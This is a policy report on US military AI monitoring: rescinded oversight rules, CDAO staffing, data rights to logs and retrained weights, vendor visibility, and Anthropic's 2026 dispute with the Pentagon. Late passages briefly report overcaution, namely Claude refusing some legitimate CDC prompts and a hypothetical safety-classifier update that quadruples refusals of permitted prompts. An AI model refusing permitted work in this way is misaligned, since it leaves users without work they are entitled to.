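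That list did not include software that identifies possible rocket launchers, but such software would have met the general definition if officers relied mainly on its suggestions when ordering strikes. A program manager who wanted to avoid the rule could have argued that the officer's own judgment was the principal basis for each strike. A chatbot that drafts routine emails would have fallen outside the definition, so agencies were encouraged, but not required, to monitor it.

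The framework was also unusually clear about who was responsible. Each agency's Chief AI Officer, a post the CDAO held for the Pentagon, had to help set up processes to measure ongoing performance and then oversee compliance. A board of senior officials had to meet as often as necessary to evaluate whether the agency's AI was performing as intended. Where practicable, a reviewer who had not helped develop a system had to evaluate it before use.

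The Chief AI Officer could waive any of the minimum practices for up to a year at a time, and could renew the waiver indefinitely. But the officer had to give written reasons, report the waiver to the Secretary and the President's national security adviser within three days, and keep a central record. The Pentagon also had to publish the number of waivers each year.

These rules are almost certainly no longer in force. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 5, 2026, "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the framework was written to fulfill a requirement in NSM-25, so it is hard to see what else "associated guidance" would mean. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and a burden on AI adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing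 Guardrails on AI*, from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objects that the new memorandum contains no comparable framework.

Trump ordered the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems to issue a replacement policy governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, by September 3. They are supposed to keep it as consistent as appropriate with the budget office's memo M-25-21, which covers AI in the rest of the government and requires ongoing monitoring of high-impact uses. A replacement that followed M-25-21 closely would restore much of the lost rule. It is unclear whether they have issued the policy.

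Two more documents were due for White House review by October 3: a joint strategy for managing AI risks, and a set of standard methods for testing national security AI, including methods for the "sustainment" of high-security systems. Sustainment is the upkeep of a system after fielding, so these methods could cover drift, but officials may classify them.

In the meantime, monitoring of AI outside weapons depends on older and less specific rules. DOT&E's 2024 instruction requires programs that buy AI through the acquisition system to plan for drift, and Instruction 5000.61 requires verification and validation throughout a model's life. Neither provides for regular reviews of high-risk software like those in the framework.

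### Maven and the chatbots

The CDAO runs the Maven Smart System, so it is probably responsible for monitoring the platform as well as for writing the department's guidance on monitoring. If the department bought Maven through the acquisition system, the program manager must have a process and metrics for detecting drift. It is unclear whether anyone regularly labels a sample of Maven's detections.

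This arrangement has the same weakness as a program office that evaluates its own product, and the weakness may be worse here. The CDAO can at least complain when an Army program neglects monitoring, but the CDAO itself would be at fault if it neglected to monitor Maven. The 2024 framework would have reduced this problem by adding a separate reviewer. DOT&E could still check Maven if the platform is on its oversight list.

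GenAI.mil, which the department launched in December 2025, offers commercial generative models to its three million personnel, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. It is one of seven "pace-setting projects" in the January strategy. Each project's leader must show progress every month to the Deputy Secretary and USD(R&E). Those reports must focus on how fast the project deploys AI and completes each operational cycle, not on whether the chatbot's answers are right, and it is unclear who checks the answers.

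A chatbot is harder to monitor than a model that draws boxes around objects. Suppose supply clerks use GenAI.mil to look up the rules for returning damaged radios. An office could write 253 questions with agreed answers, put them to each new version of the model, and compare the scores. This would catch an update that made the model worse at supply questions, but not a change in the rules. If the Army changes its returns procedure in June, an answer that was correct in March becomes wrong even though the model hasn't changed, and it will still be scored as correct until someone updates the answer key.

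The office would therefore also need to review a random sample of real conversations, using reviewers with the right clearances on classified networks. A clerk who receives a wrong answer can report it, but cannot tell whether thousands of other clerks received the same one. Only someone with access to conversations from many units can find that out, so GenAI.mil's own managers are the natural people to do the monitoring.

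DOT&E's AI manual excludes generative AI. Its general testing instruction is written for acquisition programs, and a unit experimenting with a commercial chatbot may never set one up. That leaves the ethical principles, which require the department to test the chatbot within defined uses, but those uses are hard to define when three million people can ask it about anything.

### Unclear roles and empty posts

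In February 2022 the Deputy Secretary ordered officials to issue the CDAO's charter by June 1 of that year, but two years later it was still a draft. The DoD Inspector General found in November 2024 that the office's roles were not clearly defined to the rest of the department. Officials from the CDAO and the Chief Information Officer's staff told the evaluators that the lack of policy had caused confusion. The officials responsible blamed the delay on the amount of coordination needed and a shortage of staff to publish policies.

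The department issued the charter, which settled many of these questions on paper, four days after the Inspector General's report. Under the charter, the CDAO reports directly to the Secretary. That provision was out of date within nine months, because Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the office under USD(R&E) on August 14, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

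The CDAO said the move would speed up the adoption of AI across the department. A defense official told DefenseScoop that it would not add layers of review and that the office would keep carrying out its statutory duties. The move could help monitoring, because USD(R&E) also oversees developmental testing and can now make the testing rules and the AI guidance consistent. But a CDAO who no longer reports to the Secretary has less standing to ask a service secretary to pay for labeling.

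The office has also lost staff, and in fiscal 2026 it eliminated the directorate of its chief technology officer, which had been allocated more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. An official told DefenseScoop that this had "minimal mission impact" because every directorate has its own technical staff. The official would not say where the directorate's employees and investments had gone, so it is hard to judge whether the office can still build testing tools as well as before.

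The losses are easier to see in the Responsible AI Division. A 2023 memo authorized ten posts for the division, including one for an AI ethicist. Bot Mutiny reports that seven of them were empty in February 2026, and that CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill them while the office was restructuring.

In April 2026, nearly four years after the Pathway came out, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were unfinished, according to CDAO records that EconoTimes describes. This is a poor record, but it does not directly measure monitoring, because the lines of effort cover much else and the total does not show which ones were unfinished.

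The Responsible AI Working Council, which has brought the Components together since May 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials said they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. Officials from four Components told GAO that collaboration could have helped with problems they had during the gap. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work under the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to get other Components' practices while building its own governance system.

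The council would be a good place for the Air Force to warn the Army about a faulty update to a model they both use. It has started meeting again, but it has no charter that sets out who does what or how often it meets. GAO warned that it could lapse again.

GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email, but GAO has set no date for completing them. Action may be slow, since the CDAO has yet to carry out an earlier GAO recommendation to assign someone to finish defining and identifying the department's AI workforce. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on GAO's earlier AI recommendations. Even if fully carried out, the two new recommendations would not require any program to monitor its models.

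These findings are fairly reliable because most come from the CDAO's own officials and records, and the officials had no reason to make their office look worse. But the findings describe the office before it became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, and its staffing may have changed since.

### The case for speed

In the January strategy, Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He argues that troops cannot work with models that are months or years old, and that the department should treat obstacles to fielding as it would in wartime. Emil Michael, the USD(R&E), similarly said the department would match the pace of the American AI industry.

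This argument has some merit, because if a new vehicle-detection model finds 95 of every 100 vehicles over desert and the approved one finds 90, every month of delay means more missed vehicles. The strategy also calls for giving operators AI, gathering their feedback within days and sending out updates quickly. This works well for faults that operators can see, such as a map that freezes, but poorly for vehicles the model failed to box, because analysts who also missed them have nothing to report.

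The strategy directs the CDAO to get the latest models to users within 30 days of their public release. DOT&E's usual 30-day notice for test plans would leave no time for a full operational test of each new model, but a computer can run a prepared set of test images or questions overnight. Every version could therefore still be checked within the 30-day target, though the target makes it more important to prepare these tests early.

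Hegseth also told the CDAO to create measures of how much people use AI systems and how much the systems affect missions. The department is to rely mainly on these measures to decide which AI tools to fund and which to retire. A popular tool could keep its funding while its accuracy fell, because wrong answers still count as use. But the CDAO defines the measures of mission impact and could include accuracy on a labeled sample from the field. Including accuracy might improve monitoring more than another guidebook would, since program managers would have funding at stake.

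The strategy's section on Responsible AI covers ideological "tuning" of models and vendors' limits on lawful military use, but not monitoring. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to align existing AI guidance with the strategy but did not cancel the ethical principles or the tenets, so they presumably still apply.

The Pathway describes less conflict between safety and speed. It argues that people adopt AI faster when they trust it, and GAO likewise describes responsible development as a way to help troops adopt AI quickly and with confidence. This seems right for tools whose failures eventually become known. An analyst who learns during an operation that the vehicle model has been missing 40 of every 100 vehicles may refuse to use the next version, even if it is much better.

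The greater risk to monitoring may come from a new Barrier Removal Board, which USD(R&E) was to set up. The board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, and the strategy lists testing among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". DOT&E's rules on drift, the rules on accrediting models and the monitoring clauses of Directive 3000.09 are all department policy, so the board could in principle waive any of them. It could not waive the binding provisions of the 2026 defense authorization act, which Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* discusses alongside the strategy's demand for speed. It is unclear whether the board has waived any monitoring rule. The board is under the same official who oversees both the CDAO and developmental testing.

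## The government's rights to operational data

The military can probably use most of the records that its troops create with a fielded AI system, such as drone images and analysts' corrections. Its rights to a vendor's logs and to a retrained model are less certain. Even if the military has a clear right to use the logs, a program office may have none to analyze if it never required the vendor to deliver them.

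### The standard categories of rights

Data rights are the government's legal permissions to use, copy and share the data and software it receives under a contract. The Pentagon's rules on them are in Part 227 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Since February 1, 2026, contracting officers have had to use a rewritten text, the Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, while the department works on a permanent regulation. Most of the changes reorganize the rules or simplify their wording, according to *Deconstructing the DFARS Overhaul*, a guide by the law firm Wiley. Older contracts generally keep their original clauses, which used the same four categories of rights.

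The category of rights usually depends on who paid to develop the product. It also depends on whether the item is software or technical data. Technical data is recorded scientific or technical information, such as drawings, manuals and test results.

| Category | When it usually applies | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government paid for all of the development | Use the item for any purpose and give it to anyone |
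| Government-purpose rights | The government and the vendor both paid | Use it freely inside the government, and share it outside for government purposes only. After a set period, normally five years, the rights become unlimited |
| Limited rights | The vendor paid, and the item is technical data | Use it inside the government, but not for manufacturing, and share it outside only in a few cases |
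| Restricted rights | The vendor paid, and the item is noncommercial software | Run it on one computer at a time, modify it, keep backup copies, and share it with some contractors |
| Commercial license | The vendor sells or offers the software to the public | Whatever the license allows |

The government gets unlimited rights in some technical data no matter who paid for the product. This includes tests and analyses that the contract specified as part of the work, and information needed to install, operate or maintain the equipment. Under small-business research programs, the government pays for the work but for 20 years gets only limited or restricted rights in most of the results. It can therefore fund a start-up's vehicle-detection model entirely and still find the model hard to share.

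The category of rights affects who can check a model. Suppose the Army wants an outside laboratory to score its launcher-recognition software. With government-purpose rights, it can send the software and its technical data to the laboratory under a nondisclosure agreement. With limited or restricted rights, it would normally need the vendor's permission unless the laboratory is a contractor whose main job is to give the government independent advice on managing a program. The contractor must have no ties to the vendor or its direct competitors, and the Army must notify the vendor. A vendor therefore cannot easily use its data rights to block an independent evaluation, though it can usually keep its software from a rival.

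Restricted rights also limit comparisons between versions. The program office may keep an archive copy of the approved version, which it needs as a baseline. But running the old and new versions over thousands of hours of footage on a computer cluster would break the one-computer limit unless the contract allowed it.

For commercial software, the department's policy is to accept the license that the public gets, unless it conflicts with procurement law or does not meet users' needs. Software that needs only minor changes for military use can still count as commercial, so an off-the-shelf model that finds vehicles in aerial images might qualify. The government can negotiate for more rights but cannot insist on them. Some commercial licenses forbid customers to publish performance tests, which could prevent an office from publishing evidence that a model's accuracy has fallen.

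Some of the department's largest AI deals are outside these rules. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). These were "other transactions", a flexible type of agreement generally exempt from procurement regulations. The standard data rights do not apply to them automatically, so officials have to negotiate any rights to logs or outputs.

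### Where AI records fit badly

The rules work reasonably well for the drawings, manual and software that come with a radar. The usual dispute is over whether another company may use the drawings to repair or copy the radar. But the rules hardly mention the records that monitoring depends on, which a radar or an AI model produces only once troops are using it.

Operational data may not all be technical data. A log of processor temperatures almost certainly is, because it is technical information about a machine. A photograph of a truck on a forest road is harder to classify. The rules exclude databases from the definition of software, so a large collection of such photographs is either technical data or something the standard categories do not cover. If the categories do not cover it, the contract has to settle who may use it.

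The funding test is also awkward to apply. It depends on who paid to develop something, which makes sense for a camera but not for a single detection made by software. The rules do have a test for technical data unrelated to any product, based on who paid to create the data. But if the vendor paid for the model, the Army paid for the drone and a soldier operated the system, both the vendor and the Army can claim to have paid for the detection.

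The government gets unlimited rights in technical data necessary for "training purposes", but "training" here almost certainly means teaching people to use equipment. The phrase would be a weak basis for demanding the images a vendor used to train its AI model.

### One record from a drone

Suppose an Army drone photographs a hay trailer in a forest clearing, and the vendor's software marks it as a rocket launcher with a confidence score of 0.91. The operator rejects the detection. The system logs these events, a contractor later labels the image correctly, and the vendor retrains the model on that image. The vendor developed the original model with its own money and sells it only to the military. The table is based on a contract that includes the standard clause for noncommercial products.

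| Item | Who probably holds the rights | Rule | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw image | The government | The contract rules barely apply, because soldiers recorded the image with government equipment | Who controls images from a drone that a contractor owns and flies |
| Detection and confidence score | The government can use them | The government's right to use the software, since no rule covers outputs directly | Whether the vendor can limit sharing |
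| Operator's correction | The government | As for the raw image | Whether the vendor may reuse it for other customers |
| System log | The government has unlimited rights in the parts it needs for operation or maintenance, and probably limited rights in the rest | 227.7103-5(a)(5) and (c) | Whether monitoring counts as operation or maintenance |
| Labeled copy | The government has unlimited rights if the contract specified the labeling | 227.7103-5(a)(2) | Rights in labels that a vendor adds at its own expense |
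| Retrained weights | The vendor owns them, and the government has government-purpose rights if both paid | 227.7103-5(b) | Whether weights are software, and whether the government's share is separable |

The **raw image** is the easiest case. Federal employees' official work generally has no copyright in the United States, and the vendor did not supply the image. If a contractor flies the drone as a service, the Army probably gets unlimited rights in the images if it paid for all of the work and the images count as technical data. It would be safer to state those rights in the contract.

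The Army might be able to read a **detection** but not share it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had this problem when it used AI to find damaged buildings in aerial images. Its officials told GAO that they could not share the model's outputs with federal and state partners because they had not obtained certain data rights when they awarded the contract. FEMA is not subject to the Pentagon's rules, but a military office that accepted a similar license could be unable to send detections to an outside laboratory or an ally.

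The **operator's correction** belongs to the government for the same reason the image does. It is valuable to the vendor because it shows where the model was wrong. Many commercial licenses let the vendor reuse customers' feedback, so an office that does not want its soldiers' corrections to improve a product for other buyers has to check the license for such a term.

Rights to the log are harder to settle because it may show how the vendor's software works as well as what happened. An entry might record the 0.91 score together with intermediate calculations that the vendor treats as a trade secret. The Army has a good argument that it needs the score and the software version to maintain the system, but a much weaker one for the calculations, which monitoring rarely requires. A contract could require the calculations to be kept in a separate file.

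**Retrained weights** raise the hardest questions. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training. The department's definition of software includes algorithms, formulae and related material that would allow someone to recreate a program, which could cover weights. But weights alone are not instructions to a computer, and a vendor could argue that they are a kind of database. If they are technical data rather than software, the one-computer limit would apply to the program that runs them but not to the weights themselves.

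Mixed funding makes the problem harder. Suppose the vendor spent $40 million on the original model and the Army pays $1 million to retrain it on forest images. Software that both sides paid for carries government-purpose rights, so the Army could claim those rights in the whole retrained model and let a competitor work on it for the government. The vendor would reply that its original model is a separate, privately funded part. Under the rules, officials should look at who funded the smallest part of the software that they can practicably separate, such as a subroutine. But ordinary retraining changes numbers throughout the model, so nobody can separate what it learned from the forest images. Engineers can avoid this by storing the new learning in a small add-on file, but that file is useless without the original model.

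The February text may have strengthened the government's position. *Deconstructing the DFARS Overhaul* points to new wording under which "agencies" should determine who funded each part, and asks whether control over that decision has moved from the contractor to the government. The answer will remain uncertain until a dispute reaches a board or court. An Army office would be wise to agree on the rights before it pays for the retraining, since a vendor that fears losing control of a $40 million model could refuse the work.

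### Why a right may not bring the data

The standard rights govern how the Army may use data, but they do not oblige the vendor to deliver it. The contract has to specify each item to be delivered, the schedule, and how to determine whether the item is acceptable. It should also list and price the items separately where practicable. Department of Defense rules direct officials to buy only the data and rights they need. This sensibly avoids paying for unused drawings, but it also makes a monthly log easy to cut when the price is too high, and the need for the log may not be obvious until accuracy falls.

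A deferred-ordering clause is a partial remedy. It lets the government later order technical data or software that the contractor first created while performing the contract, until three years after the government has accepted all the other items or the contract has ended, whichever is later. But officials have to include the clause in the contract at the start, and it may not cover records that soldiers created by using the system.

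The government cannot order records that no longer exist, even if it had unlimited rights in them. If a vendor hosts the launcher software's logs and deletes them after 90 days, an Army that notices in the tenth month that the model is mistaking hay trailers for launchers can get logs only from roughly months eight to ten. If precision began to fall in month five, after an update, the Army will see consistently poor performance in those logs but won't be able to tell from them when or why it got worse.

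Where records are stored matters more when an agency buys AI as a service, as in most of the contracts that GAO examined across four federal agencies. A program office can at least copy the files when software runs on its own computers, but the vendor of a hosted service holds the records and may also have replaced the approved version of the model. Under the January 2026 AI strategy, the CDAO can direct the release of any department data, but this authority probably does not cover records that a contract leaves with the vendor.

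If the vendor delivers a log in a proprietary format, the Army may need the vendor's own software to read it, and perhaps a paid license for each analyst. The contract can prevent this by requiring a documented format as a condition of acceptance. For technical data that doesn't meet the contract's requirements, the standard clause lets the government withhold up to 10% of the contract price until the vendor corrects the problem.

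Sometimes the only obstacle to obtaining the data is that the system has no export function. A ground station may display every box and score but have no way to save them. The Army would have the right to the scores, but it would have to either pay the vendor for an export function or have someone write the numbers down.

Classification can also keep a program from using its data. If the drone footage is secret, only people with clearances can label it, and only on approved computers, whatever rights the contract grants. The same limits affect what the vendor can see. A program may therefore have full rights to footage in a readable format but no one cleared to label it.

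Restrictive markings can also hinder the government's use of operational data. A vendor that wants to limit the government's use of technical data or software has to mark it, and officials may presume that they can share unmarked items freely. If a vendor marks every log "limited rights", the contracting officer can challenge the marking, normally for up to six years (previously three) after final payment or delivery, whichever is later. But the government generally has to respect the marking until the dispute and any appeal are over, and by then the software may have changed by several versions.

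### What GAO found in AI contracts

For its April 2026 review, GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies. It read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed officials at those agencies and the Department of Commerce. The four Pentagon acquisitions were Maven, an Air Force chatbot, an Army program to build shared AI infrastructure, and targeting software for a new Army combat vehicle.

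Officials at all five agencies told GAO that it was hard to establish data ownership and intellectual property rights. Some officials with more established programs thought the government should prioritize owning data over acquiring algorithms. This seems right for monitoring, because an office needs labeled images to test a model, and if it owns them, it can test any vendor's model, including a replacement.

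Maven shows how much work the contract terms can take. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's image analysis, held a two-day meeting of its lawyers, program staff and contracting staff to work out what rights it needed and how to write them into contracts. Afterward, officials said they needed more training on intellectual property clauses for AI. They wrote more specific data ownership terms into later contracts. They also found that the early contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold vendors accountable, and began adding measures of model performance to follow-on contracts.

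Another program could use this kind of experience, but the Pentagon's policies did not require officials to record it. GAO found the same gap in the policies of the other three agencies: the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government. Officials also said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI.

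An agency can lose what its staff learn about a model's flaws if they don't record it. FEMA staff who used the agency's damage model found that it had trouble telling types of dwellings apart, but they did not document this. They also expected errors on images from regions unlike those in its training data. FEMA kept the vendor for another 12 months, and staff elsewhere in the country could have used the same contract without knowing about either problem. FEMA has since retired the system.

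GAO's 13 cases are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how many AI contracts lack good data terms. But the finding about missing policies does not depend on the sample, and it is solid for September 2025, when GAO checked. GAO recommended that the Pentagon require officials to collect lessons, including useful contract clauses, and submit them to a shared collection that GSA manages. The Pentagon agreed, but it is unclear whether it has changed its policy.

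### Contract terms that would secure the data

The Pentagon's June 2022 plan for Responsible AI called for an acquisition toolkit with sample contract clauses on testing, performance monitoring, and data deliverables and rights. The toolkit was still under development in September 2025.

The White House budget office's memo M-25-22, from April 2025, generally requires agencies to include terms on data ownership and intellectual property in AI contracts. It also recommends testing models on data that the vendor cannot access. The memo does not cover national security systems, so it applies more clearly to an office chatbot than to a drone. The contract language for USAi, GSA's government-wide platform, is a good model for chatbots. It sets out who owns the data and limits vendors' access to users' conversations.

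Congress has asked for model contract terms for intelligence agencies, some of which are part of the Pentagon. Section 6602(d) of the 2026 defense authorization act requires these terms to cover technical data rights, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The terms could be useful for Maven, and other programs could copy them if the agencies publish them.

For the launcher software, a clause that secured monitoring data might require the vendor to:

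- record the software version, time, place and confidence score of every detection, including those too weak to appear on the screen
- deliver the records monthly in a documented format that the government can read with its own tools
- let the government share the records with other agencies and independent evaluators
- keep its own copy until the government confirms that it has a readable one
- keep each fielded version available for comparison with the next
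- get permission before using the records to train products for other customers.

None of this requires the vendor to hand over its source code or training method. The records are also small. A million detections at 200 bytes each take up 200 megabytes. The images take far more space, but the program needs to keep only a random sample and any that operators corrected.

### The dispute over default rights

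The House and Senate versions of the 2027 defense authorization bill both include what supporters call a military "right to repair". Much of the debate over it concerns manuals and spare parts, but the proposed change to data rights would also affect logs and models. Under Goodlander's *Amendment to H.R. 8800*, the government would by default get government-purpose rights in any technical data or software a vendor delivers. The amendment's text matches War on the Rocks' description of section 861 of the House bill. The Senate's version is section 804.

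The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) objects that a vendor would need "clear and convincing evidence" to keep tighter control of its property. The Chamber argues that the department can already negotiate to buy any extra rights it needs. IPO's *Multi Association Letter on FY27 NDAA IP Provisions* (2026), from several industry groups, adds that the default would cover technology developed with private money. It says Congress should first show a genuine need, especially since section 805 of the 2026 act already requires the department to find gaps in its technical data and negotiate with contractors to fill them.

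Vendors have reason to worry about operational data, because a competitor with a million of a model's detections and the matching images could train its own model to imitate it without seeing the original weights. This could happen legally, since government-purpose rights allow the department to share data for competitive purchasing. A company that expects to lose its advantage this way may charge more, offer an older model or not bid at all. That would hurt the military, because private companies develop most of the leading AI.

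Supporters of the House measures argue that better access to technical data would cut costs, improve readiness and let troops repair equipment faster, as D'Urso (2026) reports in *The Aviationist*. *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights* (Robertson, 2026) reports that some intellectual property scholars think the bills would still protect patents and trade secrets. The case for access is at least as strong for AI, because a mechanic can often see that a part has broken, while an analyst may need months of records to learn that a model has become less accurate. The department's freedom to buy rights later is also less useful than the Chamber suggests, because the vendor can charge what it wants once a unit depends on the software.

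The military does not need government-purpose rights just for monitoring, though. An independent evaluator that does not compete with the vendor can score a sample, then return or destroy it. A standard license limited to monitoring would protect most of what vendors care about, so they would have much less reason to refuse it.

The proposed default would also leave the main practical problem unsolved, because it covers only what a vendor has "delivered". If nobody ordered the launcher software's logs, the Army would get no rights to them. The House text covers any "other agreement" with the department, so it could apply to the four large AI deals of July 2025. The Senate text, as Defense Daily quotes it, refers to purchases of noncommercial products, so it may exclude commercial AI models. In October 2026, the two chambers were still reconciling their bills.

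Section 805 of the 2026 act, which is already law, may help a little. According to Holland & Knight (2025), it requires a digital inventory of technical data for weapon systems, a compromise that replaced an earlier right-to-repair proposal. If officials count logs as technical data, the inventory could reveal that a munition's program has no right to the munition's logs. The inventory probably would not cover software for an unarmed surveillance drone.

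Section 1637, another proposal for the 2027 act, would change the procurement rules to stop vendors from using government data to train commercial models, War on the Rocks reports. This would keep vendors from reusing soldiers' corrections in products for other buyers. But the Army may need a vendor to retrain a commercial vehicle-detection model on government footage from the forest. Unless the ban exempts work that the government requests, it could block such retraining, the usual fix for drift.

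## What vendors can see and what they must report

A vendor can warn the military that its model is getting worse only if it can see how the model performs in use. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, could not see this for the versions it supplied to the Pentagon. Under its agreement, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, runs part of the system itself and has engineers working with the government. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published do not require it to report defects, model changes or declining accuracy. It is unclear whether Anthropic's or Palantir's agreements do.

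### Three arrangements

Suppose the contractor that built the Army's launcher-recognition software also runs it, with its own engineers at the headquarters. Because they work with the logs every day, the engineers can notice that the software is mistaking hay trailers for launchers and install a fix within the week. Unless the Army keeps its own copy of the logs and has people to label a sample, it may learn of the problem only if the contractor mentions it.

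By contrast, a vendor that delivers a model and leaves cannot see how it performs afterward. If the Air Force runs the vehicle-detection model on its own computers, only the Air Force has the logs. The vendor is probably the company best able to retrain the model, but it will not learn that the model now finds only 60 of every 100 vehicles over forest until someone tells it.

A general-purpose model on a classified network can resemble either of these. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud service with safety software that OpenAI runs and updates, and with cleared engineers who help the government. Anthropic gave its model to the department or a main contractor and had no access afterward, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

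| Arrangement | Who holds the logs | Who can detect a decline | Who can push an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor runs the system on site | Usually the contractor, and the military if the contract provides for a copy | The contractor, and the military if it has a copy and labelers | The contractor, with any approval the contract requires |
| Vendor delivers a model and leaves | The military | The military | The vendor trains a new version and the military installs it |
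| General-purpose model: Claude on classified networks | The department or its contractors | The department or its contractors | Anthropic trains a new model, and the department tests and approves it |
| General-purpose model: OpenAI's classified cloud service | Unclear | The department, and OpenAI to the extent that its staff can see the outputs | OpenAI updates its safety software. Who approves a new model is unclear |

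### Claude in Maven

Claude came to be used in classified work through partnerships with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, according to Outlook Business' *US Military Was Using Anthropic Models as It Bombed Iran*. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System used Claude and other AI tools to generate and rank targets and to help match weapons to them.

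In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he said. He said he thought a human had made the final decision, as Anthropic's policy requires. As The Next Web points out, he could not be sure without knowing how the military had used the model.

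The court record supports what Amodei said about access. Anthropic could not read the department's prompts, alter the deployed model or shut it down. The government version of Claude included a tool that scored each prompt for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. Most of these details come from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, who had an interest in showing that the company could not interfere. But the government did not rebut the evidence on access, and itself relied on the declaration's account of testing.

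Anthropic also told the court that, apart from the negotiations over usage restrictions, its government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. This is weak evidence that Claude was accurate, because Anthropic could not see prompts or outputs. It knew only what customers chose to tell it, and customers could report only the errors they had noticed.

Complaints do work for visible problems. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

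Even a known error can be hard to trace in a system like Maven. Suppose an image model mistakes a hay trailer for a launcher, Palantir's software passes the detection on, and Claude ranks it as the most urgent target. Claude's ranking may have been reasonable given the information it received. To find the faulty step, someone needs the output of every step, and Anthropic has none of these outputs. Palantir or the department could have them all, but it is unclear what records Palantir keeps in classified use, or what its $1.3 billion Maven contract requires it to do with them.

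### A fixed model can still drift

Both sides in the lawsuits discussed changes in Claude's behavior that would come from Anthropic, not from a unit moving from desert to forest. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, warned in a March 2026 memo that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. Anthropic replied that a deployed model is static, and that changing it requires training a new model to replace it completely.

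The department and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behavior with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

Anthropic was right that the model does not change by itself, but its performance can still drift as its inputs change. If Claude summarizes intercepted messages and the enemy adopts new code words, the summaries will probably get worse.

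The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the record did not explain why testing before deployment would fail to identify drift. That criticism is fair if the worry is a bad update, because testers can compare the new version with the old one. But testers cannot include code words that the enemy has not yet invented, so the criticism is less convincing for changes in the field. Someone has to keep checking real summaries after deployment, which Anthropic could not do.

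Updates became the main technical issue in the Washington appeal. The judges had asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Anthropic answered that it had no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon could test models before deployment, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority was not reassured, noting that the company shapes each new version through training and that the department cannot keep using systems "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

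This concern applies to every vendor that updates a model. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the appeal hearing in May that the model was "still unpredictable". If he is right, a competitor's model needs the same tests and field checks.

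### Checking accuracy and checking use

A vendor may monitor a model to see whether it works or whether customers are following its usage policy. These are separate tasks because a model can fail during a permitted use, as when an officer asks Claude for likely launcher sites and it lists a hay trailer. It can also work flawlessly for someone who is breaking Anthropic's policy, for example by having it compile files on Americans for mass surveillance.

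Software that looks for forbidden uses would flag the second request and miss the first. It can often detect a forbidden use from the prompt alone, whereas checking accuracy requires the output and someone who knows the right answer. OpenAI's published plans for its classified service mostly concern how the service is used. The company wants to use classifiers, programs that sort prompts or outputs into categories, to verify that nobody crosses its "red lines", such as mass domestic surveillance. It also says safety researchers will help improve its systems over time, but it does not describe regular accuracy checks.

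The two jobs overlap when a model refuses a request. Suppose OpenAI updates a classifier, and the share of legitimate prompts that the system blocks rises from 1% to 4%. A headquarters that sends 500 such prompts a day would get 20 refusals instead of 5. The service has become worse even though the model has not changed, so a record of updates has to include the safety software as well as the model.

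A vendor could use some of the same records, such as prompts and logs, both to find errors and to check for uses its policy forbids. The military therefore has a reason to withhold logs from a vendor whose restrictions it dislikes, even if the vendor only wants to know whether the model works.

### How the 2026 dispute affects monitoring

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March the department declared the company a supply chain risk. It then canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

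The courts have disagreed, partly because the department used two different laws. On August 27 the California court ruled for Anthropic and found unlawful retaliation. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the exclusion under a 2018 procurement security law. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still pending in November.

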